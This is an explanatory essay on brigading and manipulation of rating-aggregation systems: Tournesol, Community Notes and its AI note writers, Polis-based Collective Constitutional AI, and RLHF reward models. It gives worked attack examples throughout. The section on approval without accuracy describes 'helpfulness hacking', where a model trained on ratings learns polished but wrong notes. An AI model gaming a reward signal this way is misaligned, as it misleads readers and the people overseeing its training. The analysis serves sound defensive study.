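Two people can agree completely and still give different scores, because they use the rating scale differently. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter rates the first three −3, −2 and 0. Another rates the last three 0, 4 and 6. The third item gets a 0 from the first voter and a 4 from the second, although neither disagrees with the true scores.

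Both voters scored the second and third items. The gap between these is 2 for the first voter and 4 for the second, so the second voter's scale is twice as wide. Halving the second voter's scores gives 0, 2 and 3, and subtracting 2 gives −2, 0 and 1. The two voters' scores now match on the shared items, and together they give −3, −2, 0 and 1, which is the true list shifted down by 1.

Allouah and colleagues prove that any reasonable method that adjusts each person's scores separately, such as rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, can fail to recover preferences that all voters share.

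The Mehestan method compares every voter with every other, which was too slow for Tournesol's small server. The site instead selects up to 100 of its most active users with a trust of at least 0.1, puts them on a common scale and fits everyone else to them. A single vouch from a verified member can provide that much trust, so a patient attacker could join this group. The site also limits each person's effect on the scale, but Hoang and colleagues have not proved a limit for all the steps combined.

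### How much one account can pull

To combine people's scores for a video, the basic rule chooses the number *z* that makes this total as small as possible:

*z² / (2L) + the sum, over all raters, of weight × distance between z and the rater's score*

Minimizing the sum alone would give the weighted median. The first term penalizes distance from zero, and the constant *L* sets the strength of that penalty. Tournesol uses *L* = 0.1.

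Each account pulls *z* toward its own score with a force equal to its weight, which doesn't depend on how far away the score is. The first term pulls *z* back toward zero with a force of *z/L*. Unless *z* comes to rest exactly on somebody's score, these forces balance when

*z = L × (weight of raters above z − weight of raters below z)*

Adding or removing an account of weight *w* can therefore move *z* by at most *L* × *w*. If five accounts of weight 1 each give a video a score of 1, its *z* is 0.5. The table shows what happens when hostile accounts give it a score of −1,000.

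| Ratings, each with weight 1 | Mean | Median | Basic rule, *L* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five of 1, one of −1,000 | about −166 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Five of 1, ten of −1,000 | about −666 | −1,000 | −0.5 |
| One of −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −0.1 |

A hostile account would have had the same effect by scoring the video −2 as by scoring it −1,000, so it would have gained nothing by exaggerating. Exaggerating doesn't move the median either, but one account can set the median to any value on a video that nobody else has rated. Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the median has a fixed limit on one voter's influence.

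Tournesol computes scores from users' comparisons, so nobody enters an extreme score such as −1,000 directly, but rescaling can still produce one. According to Hoang and colleagues, many of the rescaled scores were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so limiting how far one account can move a score is useful even when nobody is attacking.

The site displays scores on a scale from −100 to 100, using the formula 100*z*/√(1 + *z*²), and doesn't recommend a video below 20. Two accounts of weight 1 can raise *z* to 0.2, which appears as 19.6. Accounts without trust can't raise a video above that score if no trusted person has rated it, however many there are, because they share a total weight of 2. Under the basic rule, however, one verified account and two throwaway accounts could each have a weight of 1 and together raise the video to almost 29. Hoang and colleagues note that Tournesol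 could change *L* as the platform becomes more important.

### What the limit costs

The same limit keeps good videos with few raters close to zero. One enthusiastic rater can raise a video's displayed score to only about 10, and ten raters of weight 1 have to agree before *z* can reach 1. A smaller *L* would give more protection but keep these videos even closer to zero. Hoang and colleagues feared that with *L* at 0.05, only videos with a very large number of raters would get a noteworthy score. With *L* at 0.2, three contributors could push a video above 40.

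Allouah and colleagues also calculated how many raters per item guarantee that their method will recover preferences that everybody shares:

*raters needed = (8 / L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²*

In their four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so at *L* = 0.1 the guarantee requires 1,280 raters for each item. Halving *L* doubles that number. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer raters may be enough in practice. The researchers don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid the trade-off, and they suspect that no method with limited influence can always recover what a mere majority wants.

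Tournesol is far from having that many raters. The September 2024 version of *Solidago* reports that more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user and 11 appearances per video, but the comparisons are unevenly spread. In the public data, only 484 videos had at least 100 comparisons from at least ten people. One active user wrote in the forum *Tournesol (English)* that nobody else had compared around half of the roughly 200 videos they had compared.

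As of 2021, a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings. The limit prevents them from dominating any one video's score, but it applies to each video separately, so someone who compares a thousand videos can move each of their scores by up to 0.1. Unlike Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, the rule also doesn't depend on whether an account has been right in the past, so a rater who repeatedly misleads people keeps the same weight.

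### Simulated attacks

Allouah and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with 150 voters and 300 items. Honest voters each rated about 8 percent of the items on their own scale. The malicious voters rated every item and all submitted the same random scores. If 15 of the voters were malicious, an average item would have had about 11 honest ratings and 15 malicious ones.

The researchers measured how closely the results matched the true scores. With no limit on influence, the method did poorly under attack because malicious voters could distort how everyone else's ratings were rescaled. With *L* = 0.1, it did better under attack, and the limit reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers. But when ratings were extremely sparse, simple stretching followed by a median did better, because too few voters had rated the same items for the method to match their scales.

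Hoang and colleagues ran a similar test on the Tournesol system, with 30 simulated users and 50 items. Untrustworthy users preferred the opposite of what most trustworthy users liked. With a small *L*, the final scores still agreed somewhat with the truth when most users were untrustworthy. When most users were trustworthy, a larger *L* gave more accurate scores.

The second test was easier for the defense than a real attack would be. The simulation assumed that everyone with a verified email was trustworthy and that untrustworthy users vouched only for one another, so the vouching formula gave them no trust. The test shows that the system can resist a large number of unverified accounts. It is weak evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who has a few verified accounts or persuades honest members to vouch for strangers. Neither paper reports an attack on the live site.

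### When the brigade is large and trusted

Limiting each account's influence doesn't stop a group from winning with more accounts. Under the basic rule, if thirty trusted people score a video 1 and sixty score it −1, the result is −1. The sixty could all come from one chat group and still be real people with university email addresses. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources.

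Tournesol softens this by aiming for the 20th percentile of people's scores instead of the median, which requires raters below the current score to pull four times as hard as raters above it. The formula printed in *Solidago* reverses these strengths, but the stated purpose is to favor videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that half the community loves and half hates. If supporters pull at a quarter strength, getting an otherwise unrated video above the threshold of 20 would take nine fully trusted accounts instead of three.

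Hoang and colleagues tried different percentiles on the 484 most-compared videos. The videos that fell the most places in the ranking were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat.

This is close to an 80 percent supermajority rule and has the same weakness, in that one determined opponent cancels out four supporters. If thirty people score a video 1, ten hostile accounts scoring it −1 bring its score down to −0.25.

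Tournesol counts every additional member of a faction in full, whereas bridging discounts a faction however large it is. Note A from the Community Notes example had 20 supporters on one side and 5 opponents on the other. If Tournesol gave all of them a weight of 1 and counted their votes as scores of 1 and −1, the pulls would cancel out and the note would score exactly 0. Fifty more supporters from the same side would raise it to 1, the highest score anyone gave it. Under bridging, those fifty left the score at 0.16.

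However, Tournesol's rule doesn't depend on anyone's inferred viewpoint, so an attacker gains nothing by building up a false one. Six accounts posing as opponents were enough to get note A published under the bridging formula, but on Tournesol six accounts of weight 1 could move a video's score by at most 0.6, whatever their voting history.

The largest faction may simply reflect who signed up. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues expected young, technology-minded men to be overrepresented, and suggested giving more weight to members of underrepresented groups. *Solidago* points out that this would give attackers a reason to claim they belong to those groups.

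## AI note writers trained on Community Notes ratings

Tournesol's researchers hoped that volunteers' judgments would eventually help train language models, and X already does something similar. AI systems write a large share of new Community Notes, volunteers rate them, and X's owner uses data from the program to train the system that writes the most notes. A brigade's ratings can therefore affect later notes as well as the ones it rates.

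### Turning ratings into a training signal

Li, De and colleagues (2025) named this approach reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Most of them worked at universities, including MIT and the University of Washington, and three worked on Community Notes at X. They proposed that AI models and people both write notes, but only people rate them.

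AI companies often train a reward model on the choices that a small group of people make between pairs of answers. RLCF would use the whole community's ratings and reward agreement between people who usually disagree:

1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of raters would rate a note.
2. A language model drafts a note, and the reward model predicts the ratings it would get.
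3. The bridging formula turns these predictions into an expected note score.
4. Training makes drafts with high expected scores more likely.
5. Volunteers rate the notes that the model publishes, which provides data for the next round.

Training needs the predictions because it requires scores for far more drafts than volunteers could read. The bridging formula changes which drafts the model learns from. In the earlier example, RLCF would strongly favor note B, which both sides liked, while a reward based on average approval would favor note A, which only one side liked.

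Li and colleagues did not train a model this way, so their paper contains no results.

### A jury of simulated raters

Several of the same researchers had already built the part that predicts ratings. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the University of Washington, Google DeepMind and X, reports that on 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever appeared. The researchers suspected that many of the proposed notes sounded partisan or gave only part of the relevant context. In their system, a language model combines the proposed notes on a post into 100 candidate "Supernotes", and a simulated jury picks the best one.

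The jury uses a neural network trained on 2.1 million public ratings. The network takes the text of the post and the note, along with a rater's position and leniency, and estimates how likely that rater is to choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". For each candidate note, the system draws real raters at random, predicts a rating for each and calculates a score from the predictions. Candidates must also pass checks for neutral language, length and valid links.

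Using the network's most likely answer for every juror predicts a whole jury's ratings poorly. Suppose each juror has a 60 percent chance of choosing "helpful", a 20 percent chance of "somewhat helpful" and a 20 percent chance of "not helpful". Using the most likely answer would give a unanimous "helpful", while sampling answers according to the probabilities gives an average rating of about 0.7. Subtracting the earlier baseline of 0.34 gives a note score of 0.36, just below the 0.40 threshold. On real notes, sampling cut the average error in predicted scores from 0.16 to 0.09.

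In tests on past posts, the jury's top choice was the note with the highest actual score 70 percent of the time, almost twice the rate of random guessing. On posts with more than three notes, it was right only 49 percent of the time.

Forty-two paid American participants, split evenly between left and right, then compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time. In a smaller survey, 20 people preferred Supernotes to randomly chosen AI summaries 61.5 percent of the time, so the jury's selection improved on what the language model achieved alone.

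These results don't mean that three in four Supernotes would appear on X. The researchers used only posts where the jury had scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above the best existing note. Scores calculated from participants' real ratings averaged 0.32 for Supernotes and 0.24 for existing notes, so the average Supernote would have stayed hidden. Each note had only about five ratings, so regularization probably pulled the scores down. But picking the best of 100 candidates also favors those the jury overrates. RLCF would have the same problem, because a model trained on predicted scores can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

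### How AI writers joined X

X admitted its first AI writer on September 2, 2025, through a public interface. X said the bots "must earn the ability to write notes", according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

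A new AI writer first submits trial notes, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95 percent must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98 percent free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will find the notes relevant and free of opinion. Enough notes must score well on that prediction, but none of these tests checks whether a note is true.

A writer that passes gets a daily quota, which depends on its hit rate:

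*hit rate = (Helpful notes − "not helpful" notes) / all notes that count*

An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its "not helpful" ones, divided by its total. Recent notes with fewer than ten ratings and no settled status usually don't count. A writer with 30 Helpful notes and 5 "not helpful" ones out of 200 has a hit rate of 12.5 percent and can submit up to 125 notes a day. The quota reaches its maximum of 500 at a hit rate of 20 percent. Human contributors average about 1.4 percent, according to Miller and colleagues, a rate that would limit an AI writer to about five notes a day.

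The quota favors AI-written notes that appeal to people across divides, even if the AI writer isn't trained on ratings, because writers whose notes win broad approval can publish more.

AI writers' output grew quickly under these rules. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*, reported that one bot had published 1,143 notes between September 1 and mid-November. The Columbia Journalism Review cited a count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day. Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of all Community Notes by May 2026, and described the people behind AI writers as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

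### The Community Writer

In June 2026 the largest AI writer was SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. Its Notable Post Model first predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note and skips posts that probably won't. Two versions of the company's Grok model then research the post and draft notes. One of them, CN Grok, has extra training on Community Notes data so that it writes notes people will find helpful. Several filters, including another version of Grok that predicts whether a note will become Helpful, reject weak drafts. After a note is submitted, a Deletion Model tracks its ratings and withdraws it if it seems unlikely to succeed.

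CN Grok is close to what Li and colleagues proposed, but Miller and colleagues describe its training only in general terms and do not say whether the bridging score served as the reward. They also acknowledge that their comparisons between writing techniques are limited, so the Community Writer's results do not establish how much training on ratings helped.

In the four weeks from June 2, 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of Helpful notes, while its notes received 22 percent of all ratings. The number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose 86.0 percent between the start of September 2025 and September 20, 2026. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with supporting this growth, but the figure is a before-and-after comparison for all writers, human and AI.

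A rough calculation suggests that AI notes also replaced some human ones. For every 100 Helpful notes a day before the AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52 percent, it wrote about 97 of them. Everyone else, including other AI writers, wrote about 89, fewer than people alone had written before. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the share figure is from June and the growth figure is from September.

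Miller and colleagues consider the AI notes an addition to human work because 42 percent of posts with a Helpful note had only AI notes. They suggest that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write their own. But in that case, some of them would have written a note if the AI hadn't.

### Do raters prefer AI notes?

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the US think tank R Street Institute, counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts in the public data from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that X displayed these notes at twice the rate of human notes. The report also argues against stricter regulation of platforms and AI.

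Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a narrower comparison. The MIT researchers ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They were evaluating a system they had built, but they published its code and used ratings from ordinary contributors.

| Comparison | AI notes with Helpful status | Human notes with Helpful status |
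|---|---|---|
| All notes over seven months | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| MIT's AI writer and people, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same posts, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The first row compares notes on different posts, because AI writers get lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people write about any post they like. The second row puts the AI at a disadvantage because it had to wait for those flags. People had usually written first, and their notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's. The last row is the fairest comparison, but its difference is small enough to be chance. The AI's average note score was slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, and that difference was statistically significant.

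People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71 percent of the time. When their ratings differed, they favored the AI note 54.4 percent of the time.

The AI's advantage also depended on the rater's politics. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

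### When volunteers edit the drafts

In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors improve by rating them and suggesting changes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), De, Slaughter and colleagues at the University of Washington studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

Grok mostly adopted suggestions that were easy to act on. It used about 38 percent of suggestions that criticized a source, but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgment. The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions from raters at the political extremes were associated with smaller improvements.

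Only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Raters of collaborative notes were also more polarized and far more active than other raters. Feedback can improve an AI's draft, but a small, partisan group of volunteers provides most of it. A brigade could also sway these ratings more easily, since a few members would make up a large share of the raters.

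### Approval without accuracy

A reward based on ratings encourages whatever raters approve of, whether or not it is true. Suppose an accurate draft includes a fact that one side dislikes and has an expected score of 0.38, while a vaguer draft omits the fact and scores 0.45. RLCF would push the model toward the vaguer draft. Li and colleagues worry most about "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write polished, apparently neutral notes that are wrong. They expect this danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

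The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study suggest that notes can get higher ratings without being more accurate. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. But among raters with reservations, 24.0 percent called the AI notes incorrect and 22.6 percent said the same of the human notes, a difference that was not significant. The AI notes seem to have been rated higher because of their tone and sourcing. Raters can also be wrong about facts, and none of these evaluations reports having fact-checkers verify the notes.

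Bridging may also miss disagreement over which sources to trust. The MIT writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of notes by people. X's one-dimensional score leaves out the divide over trust in institutions, so training on it gives a model little reward for persuading people who distrust mainstream news.

Li and colleagues suggest helping raters with a debate between two AIs, one attacking a note and the other defending it, but they did not test the idea. The Community Writer already has a filter that compares screenshots of a note's sources with images and video in the post. Miller and colleagues report separate results only for the models that choose posts and delete notes, so the filter's effect on accuracy is unknown.

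Another risk is that AI notes all end up in the same bland style because the model learns one formula that offends nobody. Li and colleagues propose rewarding unusual wording and approaches as well as high scores, but this proposal is also untested.

### More notes than raters can read

AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them. In June 2026, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for Helpful status. The quota, the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model all address this shortage of ratings, and X has tested them in daily use. Miller and colleagues estimate that 29 percent of ratings on Community Writer notes go to notes that become Helpful, compared with 17 percent for the best human writers. R Street found that AI writers overall needed 304 ratings for each displayed note, while people needed 908.

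AI writers still waste some of the volunteers' ratings because they often correct jokes or opinions. "Note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes in R Street's data, and R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours making it.

R Street also proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with a good record, a form of writer reputation. It projects that giving enough ratings to 7,040 neglected AI notes would produce about 6,193 more Helpful ones. R Street assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that reached a verdict, but contributors may have skipped some because they weren't useful. R Street also proposes adding AI raters whose votes carry less weight than people's. Li and colleagues want only humans to rate notes because they think public trust depends on who judges them. Neither R Street proposal has been tested.

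### One company as writer and referee

SpaceXAI runs Community Notes, sets the quotas for AI writers, operates the largest of them, the Community Writer, and trains it on the program's data. To keep the competition fair, SpaceXAI has the Community Writer use the same public interface, entry tests and scoring as its rivals. SpaceXAI has also published its code and a list of its accounts.

X still has some advantages over outside developers. The Community Writer made roughly 40,000 submissions in the four weeks of the study, or about 1,400 a day. That is nearly three times the maximum daily quota of 500, presumably because it uses several accounts. X also forbids outsiders to train large general models on its content, so they can't build their own version of CN Grok.

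Bridging can keep slanted notes off the site, but it can't make up for missing ones. The Community Writer could consistently overlook misleading posts on one side even if every note it published deserved Helpful status. Human writers can fill such gaps, and 30 percent of posts with a Helpful note had only human notes. This protection weakens if volunteers come to expect an AI to write first.

### Brigades that reach the training data

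A brigade could influence an AI writer by getting bad notes published. Accounts that fake disagreement with one another could win Helpful status for a false note, which would then enter the training data as an example of what people found helpful. One such note among more than 100,000 would have little effect. But if a subject had only 20 settled notes and a group got five more published, the group would supply a fifth of the examples on that subject.

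Blocking good notes could do more harm. The Notable Post Model learns which posts end up with Helpful notes, and its inputs include the outcomes of earlier notes on the same author's posts. If a politician's supporters regularly vote down corrections, the model may learn that this politician's posts rarely get Helpful notes and start skipping them, so the AI would not draft notes on those posts.

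The Deletion Model reacts much faster. It checks ratings every 60 seconds and can withdraw a note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. A few quick hostile votes might therefore remove a note that later raters would have approved. But the model receives the votes grouped by rater position, which should make it harder for one camp to trigger a deletion alone.

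Deleted notes can affect the next draft without retraining. One of the Community Writer's filters receives the 100 most recent notes that failed, including deleted ones, and rejects drafts that repeat their mistakes. If a group got several corrections of the same rumor deleted, the filter might block another correction of it. At about 1,400 submissions a day, newer failures would probably push the deleted notes off the list quickly.

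An independent AI writer's limit drops to five notes a day if three of its last five settled notes are "not helpful". One camp would struggle to cause this, because a note usually needs broad rejection to get that status.

Li and colleagues recommend verifying that each rater is a separate person, limiting any one account's influence, and detecting coordinated accounts. X already uses similar measures to protect notes' statuses. Whether they also protect the training depends on whether SpaceXAI uses the final statuses or the raw ratings, which Miller and colleagues do not specify. Their evaluation did not include a simulated brigade.

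Outsiders could run part of that test, because SpaceXAI has published the code for training the Deletion Model and the ratings on past notes are public. They could add a few hostile votes to the early ratings of notes that became Helpful and count how many of those notes the model would have deleted.

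## Public input and user ratings for language models

Most Community Notes collect ratings from many people, and X publishes those ratings. Chatbot companies mostly have private conversations, each rated by a single user. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, instead gathered public judgment by asking about a thousand Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained a model on the rules that had support on both sides of the voters' main divide.

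### Recruiting the voters

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this screening attracted more spam.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. Participants added 1,127 statements to the researchers' initial 21 and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that training could not put into practice, such as a duty to report illegal activity.

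Recruiting participants through the survey company was the strongest protection against brigading, because a chat group could not simply send its members. The researchers also merged statements that expressed the same idea, so submitting one demand in ten wordings gained nothing. But the moderators decided which statements were duplicates or irrelevant, which gave them far more influence over the list of statements than any participant had.

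### How Polis scores a statement

The researchers collected the votes with a modified version of Polis. Polis places each voter on a two-dimensional map, using the two directions along which people's votes differ most, and then sorts nearby voters into opinion groups. Here it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. (The published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants.)

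A statement's score is the product of its support in each group:

*score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that Polis estimates the share of a group that agrees with a statement as the group's "agree" votes plus 1, divided by all its votes on the statement plus 2. The additions keep the estimate close to one half when there are very few votes. In this example, 98 people in group A and 48 in group B have voted on each of two statements, and the groups stay fixed when new voters arrive.

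| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 86 of 98 | 41 of 48 | 87% | 0.73 |
| Second statement | 98 of 98 | 33 of 48 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Second, with 50 more supporters in A | 148 of 148 | 33 of 48 | 92% | 0.68 |
| Second, with 10 more supporters in B | 98 of 98 | 43 of 58 | 90% | 0.73 |
| First, with 10 more opponents in B | 86 of 98 | 41 of 58 | 81% | 0.61 |

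To set the passing score, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic had written itself, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85 percent support in both groups. The first statement passes and the second fails, although the second is more popular overall.

Fifty extra supporters in group A barely help the second statement, but ten accounts that Polis places in group B are enough for it to pass. Ten opponents in group B easily defeat the first statement. Community Notes has the same weaknesses.

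The product also depends on how many groups Polis finds. With five groups, a statement would need about 94 percent support in each to reach 0.723. A brigade that votes alike often enough to become a separate group therefore gains a veto, however small it is. The Computational Democracy Project intends small groups to have this power, to protect against the tyranny of the majority. According to the project's *Criticisms of the Methodology*, participants in an open Polis conversation may also see results while still voting. A brigade could therefore watch the effect of its votes.

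The groups used for bridging can be unreliable. Blair and colleagues tested the Polis method on surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters marked every candidate they approved of. In the 2007 data, 47 percent of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, more than of any other leading candidate, and his supporters were spread across the political spectrum. Polis ranked him 11th of 12 because of where it happened to draw the line between groups. When the researchers hid more than half of the votes, the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate.

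In the constitution project, participants cast at most 14 percent of the possible votes on the 275 statements. Statements that nearly everyone liked would probably have passed however the participants were grouped, but those near the cut-off might not have.

Another public process uses demographic groups instead of inferring groups from votes. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, report policy guidelines for AI that had at least 70 to 75 percent support in every demographic group they checked, including groups based on age, religion, race and political party. An attacker can't change demographic groups by voting differently, but could lie about belonging to one.

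### From votes to training rules

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, replaces some human ratings with an AI's judgments. A model compares two responses according to a written rule, and the comparisons are used to train the chatbot. Huang and colleagues therefore reworded each winning statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 rules, all with equal standing, whether their statements had scored 0.73 or 0.96.

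The researchers trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Roughly half of the ideas appeared in both documents. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Its answers to opinion-survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

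People who compared the models in conversation found them about equally helpful. The models' harm scores differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The text describes this as a slight advantage for the model with Anthropic's constitution, but the table labels the row "harmfulness", so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

None of these tests measured whether the public model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow individual principles. A brigade that got a rule into the constitution might therefore have changed the model's behavior a lot or hardly at all.

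### Why live ratings are harder

Collective Constitutional AI used statements that many people had voted on. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply lacks three things that bridging-based ranking or rater reputation needs.

Most replies have a single rater. Suppose a user at position +0.5 gives a reply a thumbs-up, counted as 1, and the baseline is 0.34, as in the Community Notes examples. The remaining 0.66 could mean that everyone would like the reply (a score of 0.66 and a slope of zero), or it could equally mean that only one side would (a score of zero and a slope of 1.32). Telling these apart would take a second rater from the other side, and there isn't one. The algorithm also couldn't have worked out that the user is at +0.5, because it finds positions by comparing people's ratings of the same items. A million ratings of a million different replies therefore contain almost no information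 about who usually disagrees with whom.

Chatbot users also differ in many ways, including their politics, how much they already know, and their preferences about length, tone and how often a chatbot should refuse. A bridging model with a single dimension would capture whichever difference explains the most ratings, which might be a taste for short answers. Agreement between people who like short answers and people who like long ones would then count as bridging. A political brigade would naturally include both groups, so its campaign could be scored as broad agreement without any member faking anything.

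Rater reputation is hard to apply to language models because there is usually no later verdict to score the rater against. Community Notes compares a rating with the note's final status, and Resnick and Sami's influence limiter compares it with the recommendation recipient's own later rating of the same item. Nobody else rates a private reply, and a user who liked some medical advice may never find out that it was wrong. Code and arithmetic can often be checked, but then the developer can train on the check itself and has less need of the rating.

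*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of rater reputation that Hao and Duan proposed for chatbot training, which gives more weight over time to the most accurate rater. This makes sense if raters are estimating the same thing with different amounts of care. If they want different things, the developer must decide whose preferences to measure accuracy against.

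### A shared pool and a shared score

A developer could restore the overlap by asking randomly chosen users to rate responses from a common pool, much as X's population sample does for notes. Suppose the pool has 1,000 responses and the developer wants 100 ratings of each. If each user rates 20 responses, the developer needs 5,000 users. If the service has a million users, a brigade with fifty accounts would receive 0.25 invitations on average.

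If an attacker could open 100,000 free accounts, those accounts would make up about 9 percent of the sample, so the developer would need to make accounts harder to open or draw only on older ones. Two people who each rate 20 of 1,000 responses would also have fewer than one in common on average, which makes their positions hard to compare. Asking everyone to rate the same ten responses first would solve this, but it would use up half of each person's ratings.

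The pool could include only prompts that users had agreed to share or that the developer had written, so it would miss many of the private conversations in which a chatbot can do harm, such as those with people in distress. Users who accept an invitation may also differ from those who ignore it.

The other remedy keeps the private ratings but changes the reward model. Like Community Notes, the model would learn each rater's position and separate a reply's appeal to one side from the quality that all sides recognize, instead of predicting one rating for everybody. The chatbot would train only on this shared quality, so extra ratings from one side would do little to change what it learned.

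Such a model uses the text of a reply, so it can learn from similar replies even when no two users have rated the same one. The simulated jury in *Supernotes* predicted note ratings this way, but its raters' positions came from millions of overlapping votes. Chatbot users also choose their own questions. If one camp mostly asks about gun laws and the other about recipes, the model can't easily separate the effect of the people on the ratings from the effect of the subjects. Ratings from a shared pool would help, so the remedies work better together.

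The closest system in use is SpaceXAI's CN Grok, though its extra training uses data about notes rather than ratings of private replies and may not reward bridging.

Separating out one slant still leaves the other divides. Blair and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on finding the right divide. For every other item, it splits people into those who approved of that item and those who didn't, measures how well the item being scored does in both groups, and then averages the results over all these splits. In the 2007 French data, both versions of the score ranked Bayrou first, and in both elections their rankings stayed fairly stable when most votes were missing.

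For chatbots, the method would still need people who had rated several of the same responses. Averaging in dozens of unrelated divisions could also dilute the one that a brigade exploits. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to irrelevant items, and acknowledge that their scores can't be used to distinguish strategic voting from real disagreement.

### What rules for reward models guarantee

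Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use voting theory to choose who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it, since voting theorists have studied these decisions for decades. Kleine Buening and colleagues point to earlier research that found that standard training on human preferences amounts to a Borda count. A Borda count gives an option points for every alternative a voter ranks below it, so voters can gain by ranking a strong rival last. Protection against a brigade would depend on which rule a developer picked instead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, covers proofs of when alignment methods violate properties that a fair way of combining feedback should have.

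*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harm that averaging raters' preferences does to minorities. In the paper's test, most raters wanted film reviews with a positive tone and a minority wanted short ones. A language model trained with a single reward model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The paper proves that averaging harms a group more the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's.

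One method sorts raters into groups by their preferences, fits a reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. A brigade gains nothing by joining a large group, because group size doesn't matter. But if the sorting procedure gives the brigade its own group, the chatbot may serve the brigade. Suppose two honest groups rate answer style A 0.8 and 0.7, and both rate style B 0.5. The method chooses A, because its lowest rating is higher. If fifty brigaders form a third group that rates A 0.1 and B 0.4, those become the lowest ratings, and the method switches to B, which both honest groups like less.

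Kleine Buening and colleagues show with an example that even one rater can manipulate the method. One answer scores ½ for accuracy and ½ for friendliness, and another scores ¾ for accuracy and 0 for friendliness (the names of the qualities are only illustrative). The first rater cares only about accuracy, while the second gives each quality a weight of ½.

- If both are honest, the first answer is worth 0.5 to each of them. The second is worth 0.75 to the first rater but only 0.375 to the other, so the method chooses the first answer.
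- If the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as he likes accuracy, the first answer appears to be worth nothing to him. The method then chooses the second answer, which is the one he wanted.

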